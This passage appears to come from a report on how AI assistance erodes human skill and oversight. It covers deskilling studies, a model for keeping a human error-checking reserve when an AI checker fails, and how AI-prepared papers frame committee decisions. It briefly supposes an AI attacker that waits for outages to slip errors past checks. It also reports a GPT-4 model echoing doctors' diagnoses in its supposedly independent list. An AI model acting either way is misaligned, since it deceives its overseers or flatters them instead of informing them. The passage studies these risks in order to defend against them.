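The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could reach three by copying the AI's answers. The second experiment screened everyone before the AI appeared. There, the gap was 6 points instead of 17, and the difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

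Skipped questions counted as unsolved, so the table shows roughly how much of the gap came from giving up. Even if people would have solved every extra question they skipped, this would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers, which could reflect weaker skill or less effort. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which was probably too short for people to forget fractions. More likely, they missed some practice and got used to quick answers.

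In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final questions, compared with 76% for those who mostly asked for hints, although the two groups had done about equally well before they had the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. In both experiments people chose how to use the AI, so part of the gap may come from existing differences between the people.

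In a longer trial by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that acted more like a tutor reduced the harm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website from 2018 to 2025. Users improved more slowly if their practice records suggested that AI was doing more of the work, unless they had qualified for major contests that ban AI. The paper's explanation for this exception is that qualifying weeds out people who let AI practise for them. Practice records are an indirect way to detect AI use.

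AI does not always get in the way of learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so the difference could easily come from the individuals. But there is also reason to expect colonoscopy AI to harm learning less than a chatbot that gives answers, because the trainee still has to steer the camera, examine the spot the software marks and decide what it is.

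### Analysts and board members

An analyst's work is much more like navigating an aircraft than steering one. It depends on thinking and accuracy, which fade relatively quickly. But a senior analyst who has written hundreds of memos has overlearned the task, which should slow the loss. Junior analysts are probably at greater risk because they could spend years approving forecasts without ever building one.

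The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Wiles and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin cite. Consultants without technical training did data science tasks better with AI than they could have without it. When they lost access to the AI, the improvement disappeared. Wiles and colleagues compared the AI to an exoskeleton. The consultants had not lost a skill, but an employer who saw only their AI-assisted work could easily have thought they had learned to do the tasks themselves.

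Employers usually see only the work people do with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI use show how people apply the skills they already have far better than they show whether anyone is developing new ones. A bank may find that its analysts are writing twice as many memos, but that count doesn't show whether the junior analysts could spot an implausible cash-flow forecast. The bank may not find out until the senior analysts who can spot one have retired.

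Asking people how skilled they are is a poor substitute for testing them. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five fell below the standard for an airline pilot's licence. Pilots at least take regular tests, while few analysts are ever scored on a memo they wrote unaided.

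A bank could measure its analysts' skill by having them review old loan files containing known errors without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 70% to 60%, it would need about 350 errors in the first round and another 350 in the second. A department of 35 analysts could manage that with ten errors each per round. A board of ten directors would probably refuse to take such a test, because each director would need to be tested on 35 errors per round.

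Directors also need a different skill from analysts. Most question other people's forecasts rather than build their own, using judgement that many developed by doing such work earlier in their careers. None of these experiments tested whether that judgement fades when AI prepares the board's papers. A board makes few large decisions, and it may take years to learn whether they were right, with luck also affecting the results. If AI weakens boards, it may do so mainly because future directors will never have done the analysis themselves. Bainbridge expected a similar problem with plant operators who had never run a plant by hand.

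An organisation that has not yet introduced AI can still test its analysts' skills before it does. If it waits until afterwards, it will have the same problem as Casner and colleagues, who found that experienced pilots navigated badly but had no earlier scores for comparison.

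## How much unaided skill an organisation must keep

A bank that tests its analysts and finds they catch 60% of errors without AI still has to decide whether that is enough. That depends on which errors the analysts would have to catch if the AI stopped working, and for how long. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes a way to calculate how much is enough.

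### Why a better tool can leave weaker people

Imagine that an AI checker looks for errors in every credit memo and an analyst reviews each memo too. In Gan and Gan's model, both supply evidence about whether the memo is faulty. If the two sources are independent, their evidence adds up when measured by the square of d′, the score for how well a reviewer tells faulty work from sound:

d′² = baseline + trained skill + checker

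The baseline is what people would notice without special training. When the checker is down, it contributes nothing.

Trained skill fades unless people practise. In Gan and Gan's illustration, 85% of it survives each period:

next period's skill = 0.85 × this period's skill + what new practice and training add

Analysts get through fewer memos when they practise working without AI. An organisation that wants to keep its total costs down will add practice only if the errors this prevents would cost more than the extra practice does.

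A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled people to prevent. Analysts who catch half the faulty memos by themselves, and wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones, would catch 61% of the faulty ones if training raised their d′² by 1. With the weakest checker in the illustration, the same training raises detection from 72% to 79%. With the best one, it adds only about a tenth of a percentage point, because the analysts and checker together already catch 99.6%. The bank then has little reason to pay for the training, although its analysts would need it if the checker failed.

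Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in the quality of their checkers. Each bore the full cost of its errors and knew that skill would fade. After the checker had worked for a long time, the simulation switched it off:

| Checker (simulated) | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
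|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Untrained people would catch about 13%, so the staff with the best checker have kept very little of their skill. Gan and Gan chose the inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from any workplace. The quick recovery also depends on training helping from the next period, which seems optimistic for credit analysis.

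Averaged over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. It does worse only during interruptions, when it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%.

A better checker does not always make skill less valuable. A tool that flags an unusual revenue figure may be most useful to an analyst who knows the industry well enough to explain it. Even in Gan and Gan's model, skill and the checker can make each other more valuable if the organisation keeps false alarms below about 2.3% and catches fewer than half the errors.

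### Skill that lasts until help arrives

Retraining cannot protect decisions that people make before it takes effect. Suppose a bank needs its analysts to have a skill level of at least 1 throughout an outage. They lose 10% of their skill each month, and training that begins with the outage takes four months to help. Analysts who start at 1 fall to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 in the fourth month. To still be at 1 that month, they have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

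More generally:

starting skill = required skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

Here q is the share of skill that survives each period and L is the number of periods before new training counts.

With the baseline and false-alarm rate from the illustration, a team that must always catch at least half the faulty memos would need to catch about 60% when the outage began. A team that started at 50% would catch about 41% just before the training took effect.

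Gan and Gan call their 10% loss per period hypothetical and do not say how long a period is. A loss of 10% a month would match the large meta-analysis's estimate of how fast people lose accuracy in physical procedures, but analysts could lose skill at quite a different rate. The training delay also matters a great deal, because the bank would have to start with 3.2 times the required skill if new analysts needed a year to become useful.

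The calculation probably exaggerates the reserve a bank needs. Analysts who check every memo by hand during an outage get practice, so their skill may rise. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the requirement is smaller in that case. It is also smaller if trainees are already due to qualify, or if the outage ends before the training would have helped. The calculation fits better when people must take over only occasionally, such as directors who might face two large decisions during a four-month outage.

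To plan a reserve, the bank needs to know how long outages last as well as the average uptime. One checker might be down for two hours every day and another for a month every year, with about the same total downtime. The bank could wait out the short interruptions, but during the month-long one it would need people who could do the work, or it would have to stop lending.

### The lowest expected cost and a guaranteed minimum

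Suppose a bank has a 2% chance each year of a long outage, during which unpractised analysts would let through $5 million in avoidable losses. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. If keeping the analysts in practice costs $300,000 a year, a bank that minimises its expected costs will let their skill fade. But a bank that has promised its regulator to catch at least half of all serious errors, even during an outage, has to pay the $300,000, because the promise applies however unlikely an outage is.

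Gan and Gan estimated the cost of such a minimum in their simulation by requiring the organisation always to keep enough skill to catch 50% of errors if the checker failed. With the two weaker checkers this cost nothing extra, because the cheapest policy already met the requirement. With the best checker it raised the cost per period from 0.701 to 0.807, or about 15%. That was still much less than the 1.203 the organisation paid with the intermediate checker, so in this example it could buy the best checker, pay to keep its people in practice and still save money.

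An organisation can set a minimum level of unaided skill without knowing how likely a long outage is, which it can seldom learn from its own history. A minimum also gives more protection if errors are concentrated in outages. For example, a software update might disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time. Gan and Gan also consider an attacker, possibly an AI system, that waits for an outage before slipping errors through. A policy based on average losses would protect poorly against both. Even with a minimum, a determined attacker could choose errors that nobody had trained for, or make more attempts than people could inspect.

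Organisations have a further reason to keep too little skill when other people bear part of the harm. In the simulation with the intermediate checker, an organisation that bore only 30% of the harm from its errors caught 23% of them when the checker first failed, instead of 50%. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan also bears only part of the harm. Making the bank liable would reduce this problem but would not guarantee a minimum level of skill, since the organisation with the best checker in the table bore all the harm and still caught only 21.5% of its errors.

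### Where the model may not apply

Gan and Gan's calculation applies only once people recognise that the checker has failed. It does not cover cases like the out-of-date property values described earlier, where nobody knew that anything was wrong. Skilled analysts can make up for the failure only after they stop relying on the checker.

The model also leaves out several reasons people could perform worse than their skill suggests. They may have lost track of the loans they are supposed to judge, or be in the habit of deferring to the checker. The checker and the analyst may also make the same mistakes, for example because both rely on the same incorrect accounts. Their evidence then can't simply be added, so the formula overstates their combined performance.

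It is also uncertain how much skill people lose while they still do part of a job. Gan and Gan treat the Polish colonoscopy study as the closest medical evidence, but the other two colonoscopy studies found no lasting decline. If occasional unaided work is enough to preserve a skill, the organisation with the best checker may be in much less danger than the simulation suggests. But Gan and Gan also assume that managers foresee the loss of skill and weigh it correctly. Real managers may not notice the loss, and could end up with a smaller reserve than they would have chosen.

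To find out, Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to different teams in a random order and repeatedly testing all of them without it. A second randomised comparison could show whether extra training prevents any decline in unaided skill. Until researchers run such a study, the model is more useful for working out what an organisation needs to measure than for predicting how much skill it will lose.

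### Measuring the reserve

The test requires cases that are new to the reviewers and whose correct answers other experts have established independently. If real errors are too rare, the organisation can plant errors in memos that experts have already verified. Reviewers judge some cases with the checker and others without it, and the organisation counts both the errors they catch and their false alarms.

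These are the results for the intermediate organisation in Gan and Gan's illustration:

| | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ | d′² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checker | 50.0% | 5% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| With the checker | 91.1% | 5% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

The checker adds 6.25 to d′². Special training adds 2.46 to the 0.25 that people would score without it. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, at the same false-alarm rate, the organisation would need a d′ of 2.926, or a d′² of 8.56. Subtracting the 0.25 baseline leaves 8.31, about 3.4 times the trained skill its people have.

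The organisation should also score the checker alone on the same cases. Suppose the checker's own d′² is 6.25 but it adds only 3 when people use it. They may be deferring to it when they know better, ignoring good advice, or already noticing most of what it finds. The gap can also arise partly because the checker gives only a pass or fail, which conveys less than a graded score. Repeating this test on current work can reveal a checker that is getting worse unnoticed, which partly makes up for the model's dependence on a failure being recognised.

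A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases gives only a rough answer. For the organisation in the table, it estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors caught would run from about 31% to about 69%. That is precise enough to show that the organisation is far from a 90% target, but not whether it meets a 50% one. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16, because false alarms are rare and estimating their rate takes a larger sample. Adding sound cases may be easier than finding or planting more errors, although experts still have to confirm that the extra cases are sound.

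Measuring how fast skill fades takes many more cases. In the illustration, one period without practice lowers d′² by 0.37. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the organisation would need about 7,000 faulty and 7,000 sound cases in each of two rounds. After 12 periods without practice, about 140 of each would be enough because the loss would be much larger. A bank would therefore learn more from one large test a year than from a small one every month. It can also divide the cases among its analysts, though the result would measure the department's skill and may be a poor guide to any one person's.

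Small tests can also make skill seem to fade faster than it does. Someone who scores well partly by luck will tend to score lower next time, even if they have lost no skill. Gan and Gan correct for this by scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to adjust for chance in the other. They would also record how much unaided work and training each person did between tests, to estimate how much each helps.

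The test cases should resemble the work people would face in a failure. If a checker fails because the bank has begun lending to an unfamiliar industry, the analysts will be unfamiliar with it too, and a good score on ordinary bakery loans would be misleading. A bank may also need different tests for different roles. Gan and Gan give an example from academic conferences, where reviewers assess papers and area chairs reconcile the reviews. Between 2024 and 2025, the machine-learning conference ICLR more than doubled its reviewers but added only 32% more area chairs, while submissions rose by 60%. Similarly, a bank may have plenty of analysts who can find errors but few people who can settle the analysts' disagreements before a loan has to close.

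### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Nuclear reactor operators and airline pilots already have to keep in practice. The US rules are in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), under *Subpart F—Licenses* for reactor operators and *Pilot qualification* for airline pilots.

| | Operators of US power reactors | US airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter | Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days |
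| After falling short | 40 hours of shift work under supervision, including a full tour of the plant | Three supervised take-offs and landings, including one take-off with a simulated engine failure |

The operators' minimum comes to four to five hours a week. They must also pass an operating test every year. They practise some events every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power, and others every two years, including a fault in an automatic control system, unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved a different training programme. They can do much of this in a simulator.

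Operators on shift in a highly automated plant may spend most of their time monitoring, while the drills and the annual test cover the rare events they would have to handle themselves.

These rules may change. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists a planned revision of several sets of rules, including those for operators' licences. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September that the commission has proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight that would also apply to existing plants. The commission wants to remove outdated requirements and rely more on assessments of risk. If it wanted to use such assessments to set practice hours, it would need evidence of how operators' performance changes with practice.

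The pilots' rule covers a much narrower range of skills. Pilots can make all three landings in an approved simulator, and Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes this as a routine chore for the relief pilots on international flights. During the pandemic, many domestic pilots had to do it too. The rule sets no minimum for flying by hand between take-off and landing, or for navigating without the flight computer, where Casner's pilots made their worst errors. Meeting the rule doesn't guarantee precise flying either. The long-haul pilots in the German study flew less precisely than the short-haul pilots, though they had probably landed often enough to meet it. Airline pilots must also meet other training and testing requirements, so this rule is only part of what keeps them competent.

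American regulators have also tried encouraging practice without requiring a set amount. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, urged airlines to include more manual flying in training and ordinary flights. Three years later, according to Gan and Gan, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. The FAA also had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation stayed proficient at flying without it. The agency therefore had no good way to tell whether its advice had worked.

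Gan and Gan suggest that organisations borrow from the reactor rules by setting a minimum amount of unaided checking, testing unaided skill regularly, and supervising the work of anyone who falls below the minimum. A bank might have each analyst review five loan files a quarter without AI and take a test every year. Nobody has shown that five is the right number, so the bank should start there, raise it if test scores fall below the target, and consider lowering it if they stay well above. It should also record how many files each analyst actually completes so that, unlike the FAA, it knows how much practice its people get.

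### Alternatives to a human reserve

An organisation may not need people who can replace the checker if it has another way to avoid bad decisions while the checker is down, such as a second checker. To catch 90% of errors in the earlier example, the organisation needed a total d′² of 8.56. A backup checker with a d′² of 6.25 would reduce the trained skill it needed from 8.31 to 2.06. But the backup has to be independent, because two tools that read the same out-of-date property values will miss the same problem, and two that run on the same cloud service may fail together.

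An organisation could also delay the decision, which is often the simplest option for a credit committee. A bakery can usually wait a week for its loan, but after three months it may lose the building it wanted to buy. Suspending the service prevents new errors but does not deal with existing obligations. A bank can stop making new loans during an outage, but it still has to monitor its existing borrowers.

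The bank could also use outside experts if they can arrive before the next consequential decision. It should arrange this in advance and ask who else is counting on the same people, because many banks may call the same consultants in the same week if a widely used AI service fails.

Finally, reviewers can flag errors more readily. If the intermediate organisation accepts false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, its people catch 78.9% of errors without the checker, up from 50.0%. The organisation with the best checker goes from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no additional skill. The change roughly halves the trained skill people need for a 90% target, from 8.31 to 4.26.

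Those extra alarms create a lot of work when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 memos are faulty, the intermediate organisation would catch about 8 of them instead of 5, but would wrongly flag about 198 sound memos instead of 50. Its staff may not have time to investigate them all during an outage. If the loans are not urgent, the bank can hold the flagged memos until the checker returns, so most of the sound borrowers face a delay rather than a refusal.

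## Whether a person still decides when AI has framed the choice

A common proposal for keeping people in charge of decisions is to let AI do the analysis and people decide. This has some support from the experiments suggesting that automation does most harm once machines start selecting actions. But people can only choose among the options they are shown. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter reading a shortlist, a credit officer studying a risk score and a procurement director looking at a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision, although software has already determined what they see and in what order.

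The objection is that whoever selects the evidence, ranks the options and sets the default has already shaped the decision. If so, a person who officially leads a decision could in practice only be approving it, even though the AI was supposed to do only the analysis.

### One loan paper, from the accounts to the vote

Suppose an AI prepares the committee's paper on the bakery that wants $2 million for a second factory. The choice can narrow at every step:

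| Step | What the software does | What the committee may never consider |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Gathers the documents on a standard list | A worrying letter from the bakery's largest customer |
| Choosing a starting point | Uses last year's cash flow, the best in three years | The three-year average |
| Forecasting | Assumes the new factory is busy within a year | A slow start |
| Scoring | Compares the bakery with all food manufacturers | How other bakeries fared after expanding |
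| Listing options | Offers the full loan or a refusal | A loan of $1.5 million |
| Summarising | Cuts 60 pages to two and names three risks | The fourth risk |
| Setting the default | Drafts a motion to lend $2 million | Any motion that nobody has drafted |

The choice of which cash flow figure to start from could decide the vote by itself. At 8% interest over 15 years, a $2 million loan costs about $234,000 a year to repay. The bakery generated $350,000 in cash last year but averaged $280,000 over three years. If the bank requires cash flow of at least 1.25 times the repayments, the loan passes on last year's figure (1.50) and fails on the average (1.20). A $1.5 million loan would pass on the average too (1.60), but the paper does not include that option.

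A reviewer could check every number in this paper and find no errors. To lead the decision, the committee has to notice that the paper depends on last year's cash flow and ask what would change if that figure were different.

### Judging the evidence and judging an answer

A committee member who starts with the accounts reasons forwards, from what the figures show to what the bank could do about them. A member who starts with a recommendation tends to reason backwards, looking for evidence for or against it. Backward reasoning can catch a bad recommendation, but it gives people little reason to think of an option the paper left out. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate people's reasoning this way when they only meant to support it.

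*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) examined forward and backward reasoning in pilots deciding where to divert a flight. Pilots received recommended airports, continuous support during the flight, both, or neither. In one scenario, almost all of them came up with their own options, often by asking what the airline preferred. Most pilots who had recommendations also considered those, and used them in much the same way with or without continuous support. The paper concludes that recommendations prompt backward reasoning and continuous support makes forward reasoning easier. The pilots' own options suggest that recommendations do not always stop experts from looking further.

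One remedy is to remove the recommendation. In a design called evaluative AI, the software presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the conclusion to the person. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) used two experiments to compare this design with one that gives a recommendation and an explanation. People who saw evidence on both sides made more accurate decisions and followed wrong advice less often, but they were slightly more likely to reject correct advice.

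In another study, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts about that person. They worked alone or with one of four kinds of help: a recommendation, evidence for and against, both together, or evidence that appeared only if they clicked for it. The last group did not make significantly better estimates, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit because each participant made only four estimates, but it suggests that people may not read evidence just because it is available.

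In medicine, withholding the recommendation may lose some of the benefit of AI support. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 emergency clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children who might need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians made significantly more correct decisions when AI provided both a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some recommendations were wrong. With the summary alone, the improvement was not significant. The difference between the two kinds of support was not significant either, so the experiment does not show that the recommendation caused the improvement. Neither kind slowed the clinicians down.

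Another option is to split the question into smaller parts that people answer without seeing the AI's answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong. The paper interprets this gap as a sign of over-reliance, although accuracy did not fall on the questions the AI got wrong, so the advice did not clearly do harm there. The gap did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers. For the bakery, a committee member could estimate next year's sales before seeing the forecast, without judging the whole loan.

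### Recording a view first

Asking people for their own view first should stop the AI's answer from becoming their starting point. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this with invented criminal cases. Participants read witness statements that pointed to guilt or innocence and saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI, that was wrong in a third of cases. Half gave their verdict before seeing the assessment and half afterwards. In the first experiment, with 150 people, 66% of those who judged first gave the right verdict in the case where the AI was wrong, compared with 37% of those who had already seen its assessment.

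That advantage mostly disappeared when the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change their answer. At that step, 43% of them gave the right answer, compared with 34% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, three of which had wrong assessments, 31% of those who judged first and 30% of the other group got all three right at the same step.

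Few people simply accepted the AI's error. In the first experiment, 17% did, while about 45% moved to a "medium" probability of guilt, between the one the evidence supported and the one the AI gave. A loan committee could compromise in the same way by approving a slightly smaller loan for a borrower it would otherwise have refused.

Other results on whether people should judge before or after seeing AI advice are mixed. Agudo and colleagues describe a study by Green and Chen in which people were most accurate when they estimated a defendant's risk before seeing an algorithm's estimate. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites the same gain but describes the effect of order as unclear across the research. Mastrianni and colleagues point to experiments in which people who gave their view first were less likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. In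 another experiment, people under time pressure answered faster and about as accurately when they saw the advice first.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 70 American doctors did better seeing a customised GPT-4's analysis before or after recording their own. The doctors diagnosed up to six written cases in an hour. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who recorded their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. The three-point gap could be chance, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. They took 631 seconds per case, not significantly different from the 688 seconds taken by those who recorded their own first.

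The AI alone averaged 87% on these cases, so doctors usually gained by agreeing with it. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order protects better when the AI is wrong. Even in this trial, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after doctors consulted the AI, though they rose in 52.

The trial mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 barely improved doctors' scores, used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors in that trial averaged 519 seconds per case with the chatbot and 565 without, a difference that was also not significant. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their own trial to their system, which set out where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses. But they also note that only 8% of their doctors had never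 used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience may explain part of the improvement.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

If seeing the AI's answer undoes the benefit of judging first, a second person could settle disagreements between the first person and the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, judges the case and breaks the tie. The researchers simulated the procedure with more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos.

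In all ten datasets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. People who received advice tended to stick with their own answer, switching only 34% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and was right, whereas tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71% of the time.

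The procedure did worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong. People who received wrong advice that contradicted them rejected it 80% of the time, but tie-breakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because they often made the same mistake on their own. Compared with ordinary advice, the procedure scored 10.4 points higher when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gains outweighed the losses. A bank whose AI makes its mistakes mainly on the largest loans could still lose money by using this procedure. The procedure also can't correct cases where the first person agrees with a wrong AI, because nobody looks at them again.

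### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with AI that did not generate text. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI with a largely new set of studies. Both measured differences in standard deviations:

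| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 106 experiments | 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people do better with AI than alone, but their measured results are worse than those of whichever of the two is stronger working alone. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both people alone and AI alone when people were stronger (+0.46), but did worse than AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). One team tested the same setup on different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better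 at knowing when to trust the AI.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone, so its result is based on less evidence than the number of papers suggests. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so it probably contains few tests of the latest models. If those models are further ahead of people on a task, adding a person may reduce accuracy more. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a *JAMA* article that raises this possibility for doctors who supervise AI.

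In some recent studies, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, and people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The study links success to questioning the AI and checking its answers for errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people checking requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded. An AI tool did better than unaided reviewers on every legal requirement, but reviewers using the tool did better than the tool alone on most requirements. These reviewers followed some of the tool's wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

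The court reviewers judged one requirement at a time, which may have helped them. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI together also did better when they handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues caution that dividing the work may not have caused the better results.

Berger and colleagues' procedure shows why the gap between the person and the AI matters. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, the procedure is right with probability:

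h² + 2h(1 − h)a

If two people who are each right 70% of the time decide by majority vote with an AI that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the group is right 82.6% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the group is right only 88.9% of the time, so including the people makes the result worse. People at 70% stop improving the result once the AI is right more than about 84% of the time. That threshold is probably lower in practice because real people share some of the AI's mistakes.

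A governing body can therefore reserve a decision for a person because it wants someone to be accountable, but it should not assume that this makes the decision more accurate.

### Human staff frame choices too

Senior people have always depended on others to frame their choices. A human analyst also decides which year's cash flow to use and may leave out the $1.5 million loan. If AI's framing meant that the committee no longer decided, the same would be true of decisions framed by staff. So framing alone does not take a decision away from people, but treating AI's framing like that of staff assumes that committees can keep it in check in the same ways.

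Consulting several people is one way to catch missed risks. If three analysts independently miss a risk 20% of the time, all three will miss it in fewer than 1% of cases. If three committee members consult the same AI, all three could miss it 20% of the time. Using different models may help less than expected, because Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may make similar errors. Analysts who trained at the same bank may share blind spots too, but a widely used model can spread the same blind spot to many banks.

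Muddled writing is another clue that an analysis is poor, because an analyst who doesn't understand a business will often write a muddled memo about it. An AI's memo may not offer that clue, since AI can write clearly even when the analysis is poor. Even so, people in the 2026 meta-analysis improved more with AI when it explained its answers.

The volume of AI output also affects how much people can review. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. If AI lets a bank produce twice as many loan papers, its committee will have half as long for each one unless it meets more often. But AI's speed could also help the committee,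 because a second forecast with different assumptions may take minutes instead of days.

The biggest difference between a human analyst and an AI may be how they respond to the committee's questions. A human analyst can explain why the smaller loan is missing, and has to face the committee again next month. An AI answers faster and more patiently, but it may adapt its answer to the questioner. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's view. In a sample of 29 cases where the model had received the doctor's three diagnoses, its supposedly independent list included all three 48% of the time. In 29 matching cases where it had not received them, the figure was 3%.

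If a chair tells the AI that the committee is leaning towards approval and then asks whether it sees any problems, the AI may just repeat the committee's opinion. Human staff also tell their superiors what they want to hear, and newer models may do this less than GPT-4 did. These counterarguments are strongest for a bank where someone on staff has read the accounts and can challenge the paper, and weak where AI wrote every paper and nobody else knows what it left out.

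### Procedures for an independent judgement

A committee can start by recording its members' views before giving them the AI's paper. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants write down their conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence from 0 to 100% before the software shows its output. The paper acknowledges that this could reinforce a wrong first impression instead of reducing reliance on wrong advice. Given how quickly Agudo's participants abandoned correct verdicts, a committee should also keep the first views in the minutes and ask members who change their minds to say what changed them. It should withhold those views from the AI until the AI has finished its own analysis.

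If the two views still conflict, someone who has seen neither can judge the case. Agudo and colleagues also recommend that a third party make the final decision. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most experienced people for this role, since only some cases need them.

Members' first views are not independent if the AI chose everything they read. The committee should write its own list of required documents, let members ask for others, and have the AI's paper state what it left out. Each figure should link to the original account, but members may not check it, as Kornowicz's participants show. For a large loan, the chair could assign one person to read the accounts in full.

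Rival analyses should use different assumptions as well as different models. For the bakery, one forecast could start from last year's cash flow and another from the three-year average. If the loan is large enough, a person could build a third from the original accounts. Members should see why the analyses disagree, because seeing only a count of how many AIs favour the loan could pressure them to agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from several AIs, treats such pressure as a drawback to weigh against gains in accuracy.

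Finally, a named person should present the case against the recommendation, including what would reverse it. The $2 million loan fails the bank's test if annual cash flow falls below about $292,000, and the average over the past three years was below that. An AI can help draft this case but may leave out the same things it left out of its original paper. The evidence that presenting an opposing case helps is indirect, and the two studies that gave people evidence for and against each option had conflicting results.

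These procedures will achieve little if disagreeing with the AI is harder than agreeing with it. The World Economic Forum warns that oversight becomes ceremonial when managers have to defend every departure from a recommendation. A committee can avoid this by asking members for their reasons both when they follow the AI and when they don't.

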